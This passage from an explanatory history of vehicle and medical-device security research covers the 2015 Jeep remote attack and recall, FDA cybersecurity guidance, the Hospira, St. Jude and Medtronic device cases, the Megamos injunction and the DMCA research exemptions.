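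The Prius shows how little protection the network offered. Many of its messages ended in a check number, and a unit ignored any message with the wrong number. The check number was the last eight bits of the sum of the message's other bytes. This check catches messages garbled by electrical noise, but anyone who knows the formula can add a correct check number to a forged message.

Miller and Valasek had connected a laptop to the diagnostic port by cable, and the manufacturers emphasized this in their responses. Ford called the work "a highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle". Toyota told the BBC, in a statement quoted by Security Magazine, that it did not consider the work hacking because someone had to attach an easily visible device. It also said that the whole industry was focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the car.

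That was a sensible priority, but a poor answer to the research. Two years earlier, Checkoway and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could get onto a car's network without a cable. Miller and Valasek were studying what such an attacker could do next. But the 2011 paper named no manufacturer, so any company could assume that remote attacks were another company's problem.

### How the Jeep attack worked

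"Since the manufacturers blew us off", Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, he and Valasek decided to show that they could do it remotely. They chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, made by Fiat Chrysler. It was an ordinary car from a dealer, with no modifications, according to a 2016 US government notice, IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*. The attack went through four parts of the car:

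1. **The mobile connection.** The Jeep's Uconnect entertainment system was online through the phone company Sprint. Some Uconnect systems were set up to accept incoming connections, CERT/CC explained in its note on the flaw, so an attacker with access to Sprint's network could contact a car directly.
2. **The entertainment unit.** The pair exploited a flaw in this unit, the one with the large screen in the dashboard. Its supplier was Harman.
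3. **The gateway chip.** A separate chip in the same unit stood between the screen's computer and the CAN wiring, and it was supposed to stop the unit from sending arbitrary messages. But it accepted new software without checking where the software came from, so the pair replaced it.
4. **The control units.** With the gateway under their control, they could send commands to the transmission, brakes and steering.

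The third step would have been the easiest for the maker to prevent. Miller wrote in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019) that if the chip had verified its software, he and Valasek would probably have stopped there and shown only that they could control the entertainment unit.

Miller added that, from his living room, they could reach any of 1.4 million vehicles anywhere in the country, as long as it was switched on. The owner didn't have to click on anything or plug anything in, and the attack left almost no trace. They attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times, and it never reported a problem to the manufacturer.

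They could control some functions only at certain speeds. The functions that killed the engine worked at lower speeds, and CERT/CC noted that the cars' safety systems limited such attacks but did not prevent them entirely. Miller wrote that further research made it possible to control steering and braking at speed.

### July 2015, day by day

Miller and Valasek first contacted Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, about nine months before they went public. The company prepared a software patch, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. The rest happened quickly:

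- **About 16 July:** Fiat Chrysler releases the patch and informs NHTSA of the flaw.
- **21 July:** Wired publishes Greenberg's account of driving the Jeep while Miller and Valasek attack it from miles away. Two senators introduce a bill on car cybersecurity the same day.
- **In the following days:** Fiat Chrysler works with Sprint to block the route through the phone network.
- **24 July:** Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles in the United States.
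- **5 August:** Miller and Valasek present the full technical details at Black Hat and publish them as *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015).

For the recall, Fiat Chrysler mailed each owner a USB stick to plug into the car to install the patch, according to the National Law Review's *Fiat-Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles In Response to Security Vulnerability* (2015). The block on Sprint's network was probably more valuable at first, because it protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the patch. The company said it knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw outside the research.

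### Did Fiat Chrysler tell the regulator in time?

US law gives a carmaker five days to notify NHTSA after it discovers a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Fiat Chrysler's own filings, an unnamed third party discovered the software problem in January 2014. The company therefore waited 18 months, as Claims Journal pointed out in its report on the recall.

The company said it had told NHTSA about the flaw "in a reasonable and timely manner". It had been working on a fix, did not consider the flaw a safety defect in the legal sense, and described the recall as a precaution. A spokesman added that the company had not known "the precise means of the demonstrated manipulation" until July. NHTSA considered the flaw a safety defect and pushed for a recall eight days after the company notified it.

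The spokesman's statement is narrower than it sounds, because a company can know that strangers can get into its entertainment unit without knowing exactly how they would reach the brakes. Knowing the first is already a good reason to investigate the second. But the company's position also shows a weakness in the law. The five days start only when there is a safety defect to report, and the maker is the first to judge whether a vulnerability counts as one. In 2014 the company had no earlier cybersecurity recall to go by, because the Jeep recall was the first.

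Fiat Chrysler was in a bad position to argue because the government was already pursuing it for mishandling 23 other recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles. Within days of the Jeep recall, the company agreed to pay $105 million, the largest penalty NHTSA had ever imposed, for those other recalls and not for the Jeep flaw.

### The test on the highway

Greenberg drove the Jeep on a public highway near St. Louis while Miller and Valasek turned on the air conditioning, blasted music and then disabled the transmission. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Greenberg's description of "narrowly averting death by semi-trailer" before he rolled down an exit ramp. He restarted the car and drove to an empty lot for the rest of the experiment, including the attack on the brakes. Scientific American's account merges the two tests and leaves the Jeep in a ditch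 beside the highway, which makes the highway test sound even more dangerous than it was.

The next day, Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, called the demonstration a stunt and used the headline to urge readers not to let the storytelling overshadow the message. Miller defended it by saying that carmakers had dismissed the earlier work and would keep doing so until someone showed them a remote attack. That justifies attacking the Jeep remotely, but not doing it in traffic. Unlike Greenberg, the driver of the truck behind him had not agreed to take part, and disabling the transmission in the empty lot would have been just as convincing. The university team had faced the same choice with its two distant cars and had settled for a chime. The highway test was wrong by the usual standard of good-faith research, which includes taking care to avoid harm, though this doesn't make the flaw any less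 serious.

Fiat Chrysler objected instead to the publication of "how-to" information that could help criminals. The researchers had a stronger case on this point, because they had given the company nine months' notice and released the full details only after the recall had begun and Sprint had blocked the attack's route into the cars.

*Tempting the Fate of the furious*, an academic article on the UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules, makes the broader criticism that films and dramatic demonstrations can draw regulators towards spectacular but unlikely events and away from ordinary dangers. Hacking was not the most urgent road safety problem in 2015, but the Jeep flaw still deserved attention because it affected 1.4 million vehicles at once and could be fixed with a software update.

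### Why the Jeep led to a recall and the Impala did not

The university team had carried out a remote attack four years before Miller and Valasek did, and NHTSA had the power to require a recall in both cases, so neither factor explains why only the later attack led to one.

| | Chevrolet Impala | Jeep Cherokee |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of the car | Yes | Yes |
| First private notice to the maker | 2010 | October 2014 |
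| When NHTSA learned of the flaw | 2010 | July 2015 |
| When the public learned the model | September 2015 | July 2015 |
| Technical details | Partly withheld | Published in full |
| Time from the researchers' notice to a working fix | More than four years | About nine months |
| Recall | None | 1.4 million vehicles |

The clearest difference is publicity. Jeep owners could learn that their own cars were vulnerable and watch a video of a reporter losing control of one. Claims Journal also credits the demonstration with changing the company's response. But Fiat Chrysler contacted NHTSA about five days before the Wired article appeared, and said it did so because the researchers had told it about their plans for Black Hat. A firm publication date alone seems to have prompted the company to act, much as Google's 90-day deadline prompts software makers.

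The effect of publicity can't be isolated by comparing only two cases, because other circumstances also differed. Fiat Chrysler was in trouble over its other recalls, and NHTSA was facing heavy criticism for acting slowly on deadly faults in GM ignition switches and Takata airbags. A government inspector had also just criticised the agency's handling of recalls. The company and the agency therefore both had more reason than usual to act fast.

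GM had become much quicker to fix security flaws. On 29 July 2015 it learned that another researcher had found a flaw in the OnStar phone app and planned to present it at a conference the following week. GM patched its server by the next morning and, after finding a related problem, corrected the iPhone app the same day. Servers and apps are far easier to update than cars, so the comparison with the Impala somewhat overstates GM's improvement.

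NHTSA then opened an investigation into Harman, which also supplied other carmakers, to find out whether other cars had the same weakness as the Jeep. Harman's chief executive said the flaw was unique to Fiat Chrysler, because each manufacturer modifies the units it buys. BMW said that several filters separated its entertainment system from the driving controls, and Mercedes-Benz said only that it was taking comprehensive measures.

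After researchers at China's Keen Security Lab broke into a Tesla Model S in 2016, Tesla made its gateway check new software before accepting it, a precaution the Jeep had lacked. In 2019, Miller still did not know how many other carmakers had done the same, and he suspected that carmakers did not tell one another either. He had hoped that his and Valasek's 300 pages of papers and free tools would bring many more researchers into the field, but Keen was the only other group he knew of that had produced similar work.

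## 2013–2019: the FDA acts through advice, warnings and recalls

On 13 June 2013 the US government warned hospitals that about 300 medical devices from about 40 manufacturers had passwords built in at the factory. Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, researchers at the security company Cylance, had reported the passwords. The FDA published a safety communication on cybersecurity the same day, and its first draft guidance on security in premarket submissions is dated the next day.

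### Three hundred devices with built-in passwords

A hard-coded password is built into a device's software. It is usually difficult to change and identical in every unit, so anyone who finds it in one device can use it on the others. Manufacturers included such passwords to give their service technicians access. Rios said this practice had been "common and accepted in healthcare", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Password problems plague plethora of med devices*.

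The government's alert, ICS-CERT's *Medical Devices Hard-Coded Passwords*, listed ventilators, drug pumps, external defibrillators, patient monitors, and surgical and laboratory equipment. On some of these devices, a person with the password could change critical settings or replace the built-in software. Earlier researchers had attacked one product at a time, so a manufacturer could treat each finding as another company's mistake, which was harder to do with a list of 40 companies.

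However, the alert did not name the companies or models, so a hospital couldn't tell from it whether its own ventilators were affected. ICS-CERT and the FDA had sent the companies the report and were still asking them to confirm it, so the figure of 300 was the researchers' own. Digital Bond, an industrial cybersecurity consultancy, asked what anyone was supposed to do with such an alert. It had seen similar warnings about industrial controllers lead to nothing for years, and hoped the FDA would do better. But naming 300 devices with passwords that nobody could quickly change would also have helped attackers.

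Chemical Facility Security News (2013) pointed out that the press had covered the findings since at least January, and suggested that the June timing probably had more to do with the draft guidance. That is plausible. The researchers supplied the evidence, but the FDA was already under pressure to produce a plan because GAO had told it nine months earlier to pay more attention to deliberate attacks.

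Some people in the industry wanted more than advice. In eWeek's *FDA, DHS Warn Medical Device Makers, Hospitals on Cyber-Threats* (2013), Mac McMillan, who ran the security firm CynergisTek, said that companies were building devices on operating systems that nobody could patch. He called for a certification standard that every device would have to meet. As the law firm Hunton told its clients, the draft guidance would create no legal obligations for manufacturers, even in its final version.

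### What the FDA asked for in 2014

The final version, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), came out on 2 October 2014. It asked manufacturers to include five things when they submitted a device for review:

1. a list of the security risks they had considered, both intentional and unintentional, and of the protections they had chosen, with reasons;
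2. a table linking each protection to the risks it addresses;
3. a summary of their plan for supplying tested software updates throughout the device's life;
4. a summary of how they keep the software free of tampering until the device leaves their control;
5. instructions for users on precautions such as firewalls and antivirus software.

The word "intentional" in the first item addresses GAO's main criticism. The guidance also covered the three areas that GAO had found missing even from the FDA's 2012 review. The update plan dealt with patching. For technical audit, the FDA suggested that devices detect and log break-ins, and for incident response, it suggested telling users what to do after a break-in.

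The suggested protections would have stopped most of the attacks described so far. They included checking who is giving commands, accepting only software the manufacturer has signed, and avoiding hard-coded passwords. The FDA also addressed the old worry about emergencies, saying that security should not unreasonably hinder access to a device staff need in a hurry.

These were only recommendations, but the FDA tied them to a rule that was already binding. Its quality regulation requires manufacturers to validate their software and analyse its risks, and the guidance advised them to make cybersecurity part of that analysis. A company that left cybersecurity out could expect questions from a reviewer who had the power to delay its product.

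The guidance had two large gaps. It dealt with products not yet on the market, so it did little about the pumps and implants patients were already using. It also contained nothing about outside researchers or how companies should respond when one contacted them. Both gaps mattered in the next case, which had begun five months before the guidance appeared.

### Hospira's infusion pumps, 2014–2015

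An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. Hospira was a leading supplier, with more than 400,000 pumps in hospitals worldwide in 2007, according to the BBC's *Hospital drug pumps are hackable, experts warn*. Rios examined Hospira's LifeCare PCA pump, which lets patients give themselves painkillers.

Such a pump stores a drug library, a list of the highest and lowest safe amounts of each drug. If a nurse types 100 instead of 10, the pump can catch the error. Rios found that the LifeCare pump accepted a new library from anyone on the hospital's network. An attacker who raised the limits would stop the pump from catching dangerous doses, but would not directly change any patient's dose.

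ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2015) lists further flaws. One network connection gave full control of the pump's communications module without a password, a flaw that scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The pump also had hard-coded passwords and stored the keys to the hospital's Wi-Fi unencrypted. ICS-CERT judged that an attacker with little skill could exploit four of the five flaws.

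Rios used coordinated disclosure, and ICS-CERT began working with Hospira on his findings in May 2014. He also suggested that Hospira check whether its other pumps had the same problems. Five months later he received notice that the company was "not interested in verifying that other pumps are vulnerable", according to his blog, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *'Medjacking' Threat Has Hospitals Alarmed*.

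A second researcher, Jeremy Richards, found the flaws independently. On 29 April 2015 Rios told Richards on Twitter that he had reported them a year earlier, "but feel free to publish!" Richards did so, according to Kaspersky, a security company. ICS-CERT published its first advisory on 5 May because of the public disclosures, according to its *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities*. The FDA followed on 13 May. According to Fortune (2015), Rios said that the authorities had ignored him for over a year and that the FDA had acted only because someone else had gone public.

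The agency's account partly supports him. FDA's *Cybersecurity*, a running list of alerts, says in its May 2015 entry that the FDA and Hospira "became aware" of the flaws after an independent researcher released information about them. Hospira had known of Rios's findings for a year by then, and it told the BBC that it had been working with the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security "for some time". The entry may refer only to the extra flaws that Richards published, but in either case the official warnings to hospitals came after publication.

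#### Hospira's defence

Hospira said that an attacker would first have to get through several layers of hospital network security. This is a weak defence for a device that doesn't check who is connecting to it, because a patient, a visitor or an infected office computer may already be on the network. The company also told ICS-CERT that nobody could operate the LifeCare pump remotely, because a clinician had to stand at the pump and enter the dose. This was a better defence, and if true, it limited what the attack on the drug library could do.

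Rios planned to build a demonstration to prove the company wrong. Writing about the dispute in *Hacking Drug Pumps*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) objected that people believe a product is secure until someone shows otherwise, and wanted them to presume it insecure instead. Because the burden of proof was on Rios, he had to buy more pumps himself and test them.

On 8 June 2015 Rios announced that several other Hospira pumps used identical communications software and had the same weaknesses. *Security Researcher Says Additional Hospira Infusion Pumps Vulnerable to Hacking* (Gaffney, 2015) cites a Wired report that the FDA already knew and had asked him to hold the information back. He refused because Hospira would not acknowledge the problem and hospitals deserved to know at once. His decision is easy to defend, because he had tried private disclosure for over a year and CERT/CC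 counts a maker's denial as a reason to publish early.

ICS-CERT also published claims from the researcher about the Plum A+ pump that Hospira had not validated. Its advisory on the additional models, *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities*, included the claim that the pump carried out commands from unauthorised devices. ICS-CERT labelled these claims as unconfirmed and published them so that hospitals could take precautions.

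#### The FDA tells hospitals to stop using a pump

Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed the most serious claim for one model, the Symbiq. Someone on the hospital's network could control the pump and change the dose. On 31 July 2015, a week after the Jeep recall, the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) "strongly" encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump. The agency had never before told caregivers to abandon a particular pump because of hacking, according to KERA's *Smart Medical Devices Call For Smarter Cyber Security*. The Department of Homeland Security had issued a warning about ten days before the FDA did, according to Reuters (Finkle, 2015, *FDA warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps*).

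Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would withdraw the Symbiq for unrelated reasons, and had retired it two months before the FDA's warning, so the warning was less bold than it looks. The FDA asked hospitals to speed up a change they already had to make but did not order a recall, and Hospira lost few sales.

The LifeCare pump was harder to deal with. Hospira's fix was a new version, which it could not sell without FDA clearance. The FDA says it typically does not review changes made only to improve security, but this was a new model with its own 510(k) submission, which was still under review in mid-May 2015. The premarket review that gives the FDA influence over security was therefore also delaying the fix.

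Until the new version arrived, a hospital could disconnect its pumps from the network. Staff would then have to update the drug library on every pump by hand, which ICS-CERT warned was laborious and prone to error. Hospitals had connected the pumps partly to avoid such errors. A hospital with good network security might reasonably have left its pumps connected, because a typing error was much more likely than an attack.

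According to Motherboard, Hospira later refused to give Richards a security update for the LifeCare PCA5, which made it harder for him to check whether the fix worked.

### The 2016 guidance: less paperwork for a fast repair

In January 2016, about six months after the Symbiq warning, the FDA published draft guidance on the cybersecurity of devices already in use. It issued the final version, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), on 28 December. Like the 2014 document, the guidance was only advice, but it offered companies an incentive to follow it.

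The offer concerned manufacturers' existing duty to report corrections that reduce a risk to health. If every security patch counted as such a correction, a company might avoid issuing patches. The FDA therefore divided vulnerabilities into two groups, based on how easily someone could exploit them and how badly a patient could be hurt.

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low | The remaining risk of patient harm is unacceptable |
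| An example from the guidance | A database flaw lets a stranger read patient records but not alter them | A stranger can reprogram an implant because of a hard-coded password |
| How the FDA treats the fix | As a routine improvement | As a correction of a risk to health |
| Report to the FDA | Generally none, apart from annual reports for the highest-risk devices | Required, unless the company meets four conditions |

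For an uncontrolled risk, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the reporting rule if:

1. nobody knew of a death or serious injury connected with the flaw;
2. the company told its customers within 30 days of learning of the flaw, described any temporary precautions and made a plan to fix it;
3. the company released a tested fix within 60 days;
4. the company took an active part in an information sharing and analysis organisation, a group through which companies exchange warnings about threats and flaws.

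If a company did not address an uncontrolled risk in its device, the device might violate the law, and the FDA could take enforcement action.

These deadlines were short by the standards of the time. Had the guidance existed when Hospira learned of Rios's findings in May 2014, and had the company rated the risk as uncontrolled, it would have had to warn hospitals in June and release a fix in July to qualify. Rios was still waiting for a fix more than 400 days after his report. Sixty days is also shorter than the 90 that Google's Project Zero gives software companies, who can usually send out a patch without testing whether it might stop someone's heart. (The limit applies to releasing the fix. Hospitals could take much longer to install it.)

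The guidance also filled the other gap of 2014. It named independent security researchers as a source of information and advised every manufacturer to adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, which should include acknowledging the researcher's report. But adopting a policy was not one of the four conditions for relief, so a company without one could still qualify if it met the deadlines and shared information with its peers.

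The scheme also let the manufacturer make the most important decision, whether a risk was "controlled" or "uncontrolled". The company based this on its own estimates of how easily the flaw could be exploited and how much harm could result. The FDA suggested using a public scoring system, which made the decision easier to check. But a company that believed, as Hospira had, that hospital firewalls would stop an attacker could still rate the risk as controlled and report nothing. Fiat Chrysler had used similar discretion when it decided that the Jeep flaw was not a safety defect.

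The first condition was also weak. GAO had already found that doctors would rarely recognise an attack, so "no known deaths" would nearly always be true.

### St. Jude's heart devices, 2016–2017

Four months before the guidance became final, a small security company, MedSec, disclosed flaws in a way the FDA had not planned for. MedSec had studied pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, along with the Merlin@home transmitter, a bedside unit that sends the implant's data to the clinic. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, instead of reporting them to St. Jude.

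Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. It published MedSec's findings on 25 August 2016, and MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet did. The report described attacks that could crash an implant or drain its battery, but left out the technical details needed to reproduce them. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5 percent that day, while Abbott Laboratories was preparing to buy the company.

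#### Was it right to profit from the disclosure?

MedSec and Muddy Waters argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have concealed a private report or gone to court to suppress it. Hospira's treatment of Rios made this fear believable. Research on implants is also expensive, because the implants and the devices used to program them are hard to obtain. A manufacturer would find a falling share price harder to ignore than a free report, so on this view investors could apply the pressure that regulators had not.

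The argument against the arrangement is that patients learned of the danger before anyone could fix it. They could not unplug a pacemaker, and some might have wanted surgery to replace it, although surgery carries a far more certain risk than hacking. A short seller also earns more from an alarming report than from an accurate one, and earns nothing if the company quietly repairs the flaw first. Coordinated disclosure gives the company time to make that repair.

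The second argument is stronger. MedSec's fears about St. Jude may have been justified, but MedSec could have tested them by going to ICS-CERT or the FDA and setting a firm date for publication. Miller and Valasek had shown a year earlier that a publication date can be enough to make a company act. MedSec didn't try this, and the financial arrangement gave it a reason not to. Holding back the technical details did reduce the danger to patients considerably.

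#### The dispute over the evidence

St. Jude called the report false and misleading, and in September 2016 it sued both firms for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Kevin Fu of the 2008 defibrillator study, gave the company some support at first. They found that a properly working implant not connected to a heart produced the same error messages that Muddy Waters had offered as proof of a crash. They concluded that this evidence was inconclusive, but did not claim that the implants were secure.

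In October the security company Bishop Fox reported that it had reproduced attacks on the implants. Muddy Waters and MedSec had hired it for their defence in the lawsuit, so it was not neutral. The public now had two technical reports from experts and no good way to choose between them. Doctors and patients needed an answer from someone with no financial interest in the manufacturer's share price.

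On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that St. Jude's heart devices had vulnerabilities. An attacker who tampered with the home transmitter could reach a patient's implant and drain its battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude released a patch that installed itself if the patient left the transmitter plugged in and online. The FDA advised patients to keep using their devices because the benefits outweighed the risk.

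This did not confirm everything in the Muddy Waters report, and the Michigan team's criticism of the supposed crash still stood. But St. Jude had been wrong to dismiss all of the report's findings. MedSec's low opinion of St. Jude also had some basis. In April 2017 the FDA sent Abbott, which by then owned the company, a warning letter about St. Jude's handling of battery failures and cybersecurity. According to the letter, St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 and had not properly included the findings in its own risk evaluations.

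#### A correction for 465,000 pacemakers

The transmitter patch closed one route to the implants but did not change the implants. On 29 August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report, the FDA announced new built-in software for Abbott's pacemakers. In its list of alerts, the FDA credits "an independent research firm" with discovering the "confirmed vulnerabilities". The new software made the pacemaker check that a device was authorised before accepting its commands. The 2008 study had found that a Medtronic defibrillator lacked this protection.

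The correction covered about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The FDA classed it as a recall, although no one had to have a pacemaker removed. Staff at a clinic installed the software by radio in a few minutes. The update had a very small chance of failing and disrupting the pacemaker, so the FDA and Abbott told patients to discuss it with their doctors. Waiting could be a reasonable choice for someone whose heart depended entirely on the device. Abbott's defibrillators got an update in April 2018.

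The recall shows that researchers could bring about a very large repair without any new law. But the repair depended heavily on the implants being able to accept new software, which some of Medtronic's insulin pumps could not do.

### Medtronic's MiniMed pumps, 2019

On 27 June 2019 the FDA warned that strangers might be able to control certain Medtronic insulin pumps. Medtronic recalled the MiniMed 508 and the MiniMed Paradigm series, the family of pumps that Jay Radcliffe had attacked in 2011. Someone nearby could send radio commands to a pump and make it deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not fix the old pumps with an update, so the FDA recommended that patients replace them with models "better equipped to protect them". About 4,000 people in the United States were known to be using the recalled pumps.

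The recall came nearly eight years after Radcliffe named the Paradigm pumps and Medtronic called the threat theoretical. By then other researchers had taken up the problem, including Rios and his colleague Jonathan Butts. They told Wired in July 2019 that they had grown frustrated with the slow response and built a phone app that could give a pump's wearer repeated doses of insulin or withhold it. They had shown the app to officials before the recall. As with the cars, experts had known about the problem for years, and action came after someone demonstrated it in a way anyone could understand.

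By 2019 the recall was also fairly cheap, because the pumps were old, many patients had already moved to newer ones, and Medtronic had replacements to offer. In 2011 Medtronic was still selling the pumps and would have had to repair or replace them, so it had more to lose by admitting the flaw. Because of the delay, patients bore the risk while the pumps gradually went out of use, much as GM's drivers had.

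The FDA did not always recommend replacing a vulnerable device. Three months before the pump recall, it had announced flaws in the radio link between Medtronic's heart implants and the equipment that communicates with them, and told patients to keep using the implants. The different advice makes sense because replacing a defibrillator requires an operation, while a patient can swap an external pump at home.

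Replacing the pumps did not end the problem, because the newer MiniMed 600 series was also vulnerable. The FDA issued an alert about it in September 2022. These pumps were much harder to attack, since an attacker had to be nearby while the owner was pairing the pump with its other parts.

### No known victims

In each of these cases the FDA said it knew of no patient whom a hacker had injured or killed. In its list of alerts, the agency says the same about every flaw from 2013 onwards, and adds that it knows of no deliberate attack on a particular device in clinical use. The list does not cover ordinary computer crime, such as the WannaCry ransomware that spread through hospitals in 2017.

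GAO had explained in 2012 why the absence of known attacks on patients proves little, and the FDA never claimed that it proved the devices safe. Still, after researchers had published attacks for eleven years, many murders by insulin pump would probably have come to light. The sceptics on the diabetes forums had been right that few people, if any, would want to kill someone this way. But the FDA feared that a flaw shared by hundreds of thousands of devices would remain unfixed until someone did.

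The FDA acted on that fear increasingly often. Its list contains two entries for 2013 to 2016 and seven for 2017 to 2019. Part of the increase must come from researchers looking harder and companies reporting more, so it does not mean that devices were getting worse. But nearly every entry concerns a product the FDA had already allowed onto the market, and after 2014 it could still only recommend that manufacturers build the next one differently.

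## 2013–2024: legal protection for researchers and their work with regulators

Three years before St. Jude sued MedSec over findings that were already public, Volkswagen went to court to stop researchers from publishing theirs. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, had broken Megamos Crypto, an anti-theft system in millions of cars. On 25 June 2013 the High Court in London barred them from publishing the details, and their full paper came out two years late.

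### The Megamos injunction

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right chip, usually embedded in the key, is nearby. With Megamos Crypto, the car and the chip prove to each other that they hold the same 96-bit secret key. The algorithm they use to do this was also secret. The French company Thales designed it in the 1990s and licensed it to the Swiss chip maker EM Microelectronic, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). EM sold chips to the parts supplier Delphi, which sold complete immobilisers to Volkswagen and many other carmakers.

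Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, explain that local police had told them about car thefts nobody could account for. The police suspected that thieves were using electronic tools to get past immobilisers. Extracting the algorithm from the chip itself would have cost about €50,000. The researchers instead bought Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product for making car keys, and worked out the algorithm from its software. They then found three attacks:

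- An attacker who listens to two exchanges between a car and its key can calculate the secret key, though this takes a great deal of computing.
- Many chips let anyone overwrite their memory, and they stored the secret key in six separate pieces. An attacker could therefore test guesses piece by piece, which took about 200,000 attempts and 30 minutes. The team started several cars this way.
- Some carmakers had chosen weak secret keys, such as ones that began with 32 zeros. A laptop could find one in a few minutes.

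Anyone with a suitable reader, even the car's owner, could prevent the second attack simply by locking the chip's memory. The court case was about the first attack, because explaining it meant publishing the algorithm.

The team told EM in November 2012 and planned to publish at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. That gave EM nine months' notice, when the usual period was about six weeks for software and six months for hardware. But EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Garcia had moved from the Netherlands to Birmingham that February, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

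Volkswagen argued that publication would help thieves steal millions of cars, and it wanted the algorithm removed from the paper. IOL reported that the researchers called this fear overblown, said they had warned the chip's manufacturer months before, and argued that a gag would interfere with legitimate academic work.

English law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought and learn how it works, but the judge, Colin Birss, thought that Tango's makers had probably misused a trade secret and that the academics should have realised it. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a court may restrain publication before a trial only if the claimant is likely to win, and Birss found that Volkswagen or Thales probably would. He then weighed academic free speech against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", and gave the cars' security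 more weight. He called the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure "a self-justification".

Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, criticised the ruling in an article that Barnold Law (2013) quotes at length. The judge had understood responsible disclosure to mean warning the manufacturer in advance, and had left out the publication date, which researchers fix at the start so that companies cannot delay forever. He had also accepted that other people could obtain and publish the algorithm without the companies' permission.

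Volkswagen's best argument was that it had known of the problem for only a month and that nobody could repair millions of cars in that time. A delay of a few months would therefore have been reasonable. An order "until further notice" was much harder to justify, because it protected the cars only from thieves who did not already know the algorithm, and a tool containing it was on sale for €1,000. The researchers also suffered for a failure in the supply chain, since nobody at EM or Delphi seems to have passed on their warning in time.

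In a similar case in 2008, a Dutch court had instead rejected the chip maker NXP's attempt to stop another Radboud team from publishing flaws in a public transport card. The judge held that a democratic society needs scientists to be able to publish their results.

Verdult spoke at the 2013 conference without describing the algorithm. He and his co-authors also posted a cryptographic hash of their paper, a kind of fingerprint that would let them prove later what they had written. After long negotiations, they published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

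### Why copyright law mattered

Researchers in the United States faced a different obstacle, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The law is best known for targeting piracy, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2015) gives the example of decrypting a film on a DVD. Software is also copyrighted, and carmakers and device makers locked theirs with encryption, passwords and disabled ports. A car owner who broke the encryption on the car's brake software could therefore violate section 1201 even without selling copies of the software.

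The act has permanent exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, but researchers considered them too uncertain to rely on. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The earlier exemptions for security research were narrow. One from 2006 covered music CDs, and one from 2010 covered video games.

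### The 2015 exemption

Academic computer scientists asked for an exemption for research on all software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for one on vehicles. The Medical Device Research Coalition, a group of patients and researchers that included Jay Radcliffe, asked for one on implants and their monitors. EFF argued that nobody buys a car's software separately from the car, so studying it could not cost the manufacturer any sales.

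According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), General Motors, John Deere and the main car industry associations objected to the vehicle exemption, and AdvaMed, the device industry's association, objected to the one for implants. They argued that the permanent exceptions were enough, that manufacturers often authorised outside research anyway, and that published flaws could help criminals. They also wanted any exemption to require researchers to give manufacturers time to fix flaws. GM's own record weakened its case for this requirement, because it had taken more than four years to fix the Impala.

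The Copyright Office also consulted other agencies, and the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA all had significant reservations. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, worried that researchers might not understand how their work could affect safety, or how hard it is to repair cars already on the road. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, instead wanted a broad exemption for all software and thought that other laws could deal with safety.

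The Register concluded that security research was probably lawful fair use and that software locks had hindered it. On her advice, the Librarian granted an exemption on these conditions:

- The researcher had acquired the product lawfully.
- The product was a consumer device, a voting machine, a land vehicle, or an implant or its home monitor. No patient could be using the medical device or use it later.
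- The research took place in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm.
- The researcher used the results primarily to make such products safer, and not in a way that helped people infringe copyright.
- The work broke no other law.

Researchers had to wait a year to use the exemption, until 28 October 2016, so that other agencies could prepare. The delay, which did not apply to voting machines, took up a third of the exemption's three-year term. The Register did not require researchers to notify the manufacturer first, because opinions on disclosure were too divided.

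Several of the best-known projects would have failed these conditions. Radcliffe had attacked the insulin pump he was wearing. The hospital pumps Billy Rios studied were neither implants nor consumer products, and the U.S. Copyright Office noted that nobody had submitted specific evidence about medical devices outside the body. Miller and Valasek's work on their own Jeep would probably have qualified, but not their test on the highway. Public Knowledge (2015), a consumer group, welcomed the exemption but complained that its limits left people unsure when they could use it.

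### Later changes to the exemption

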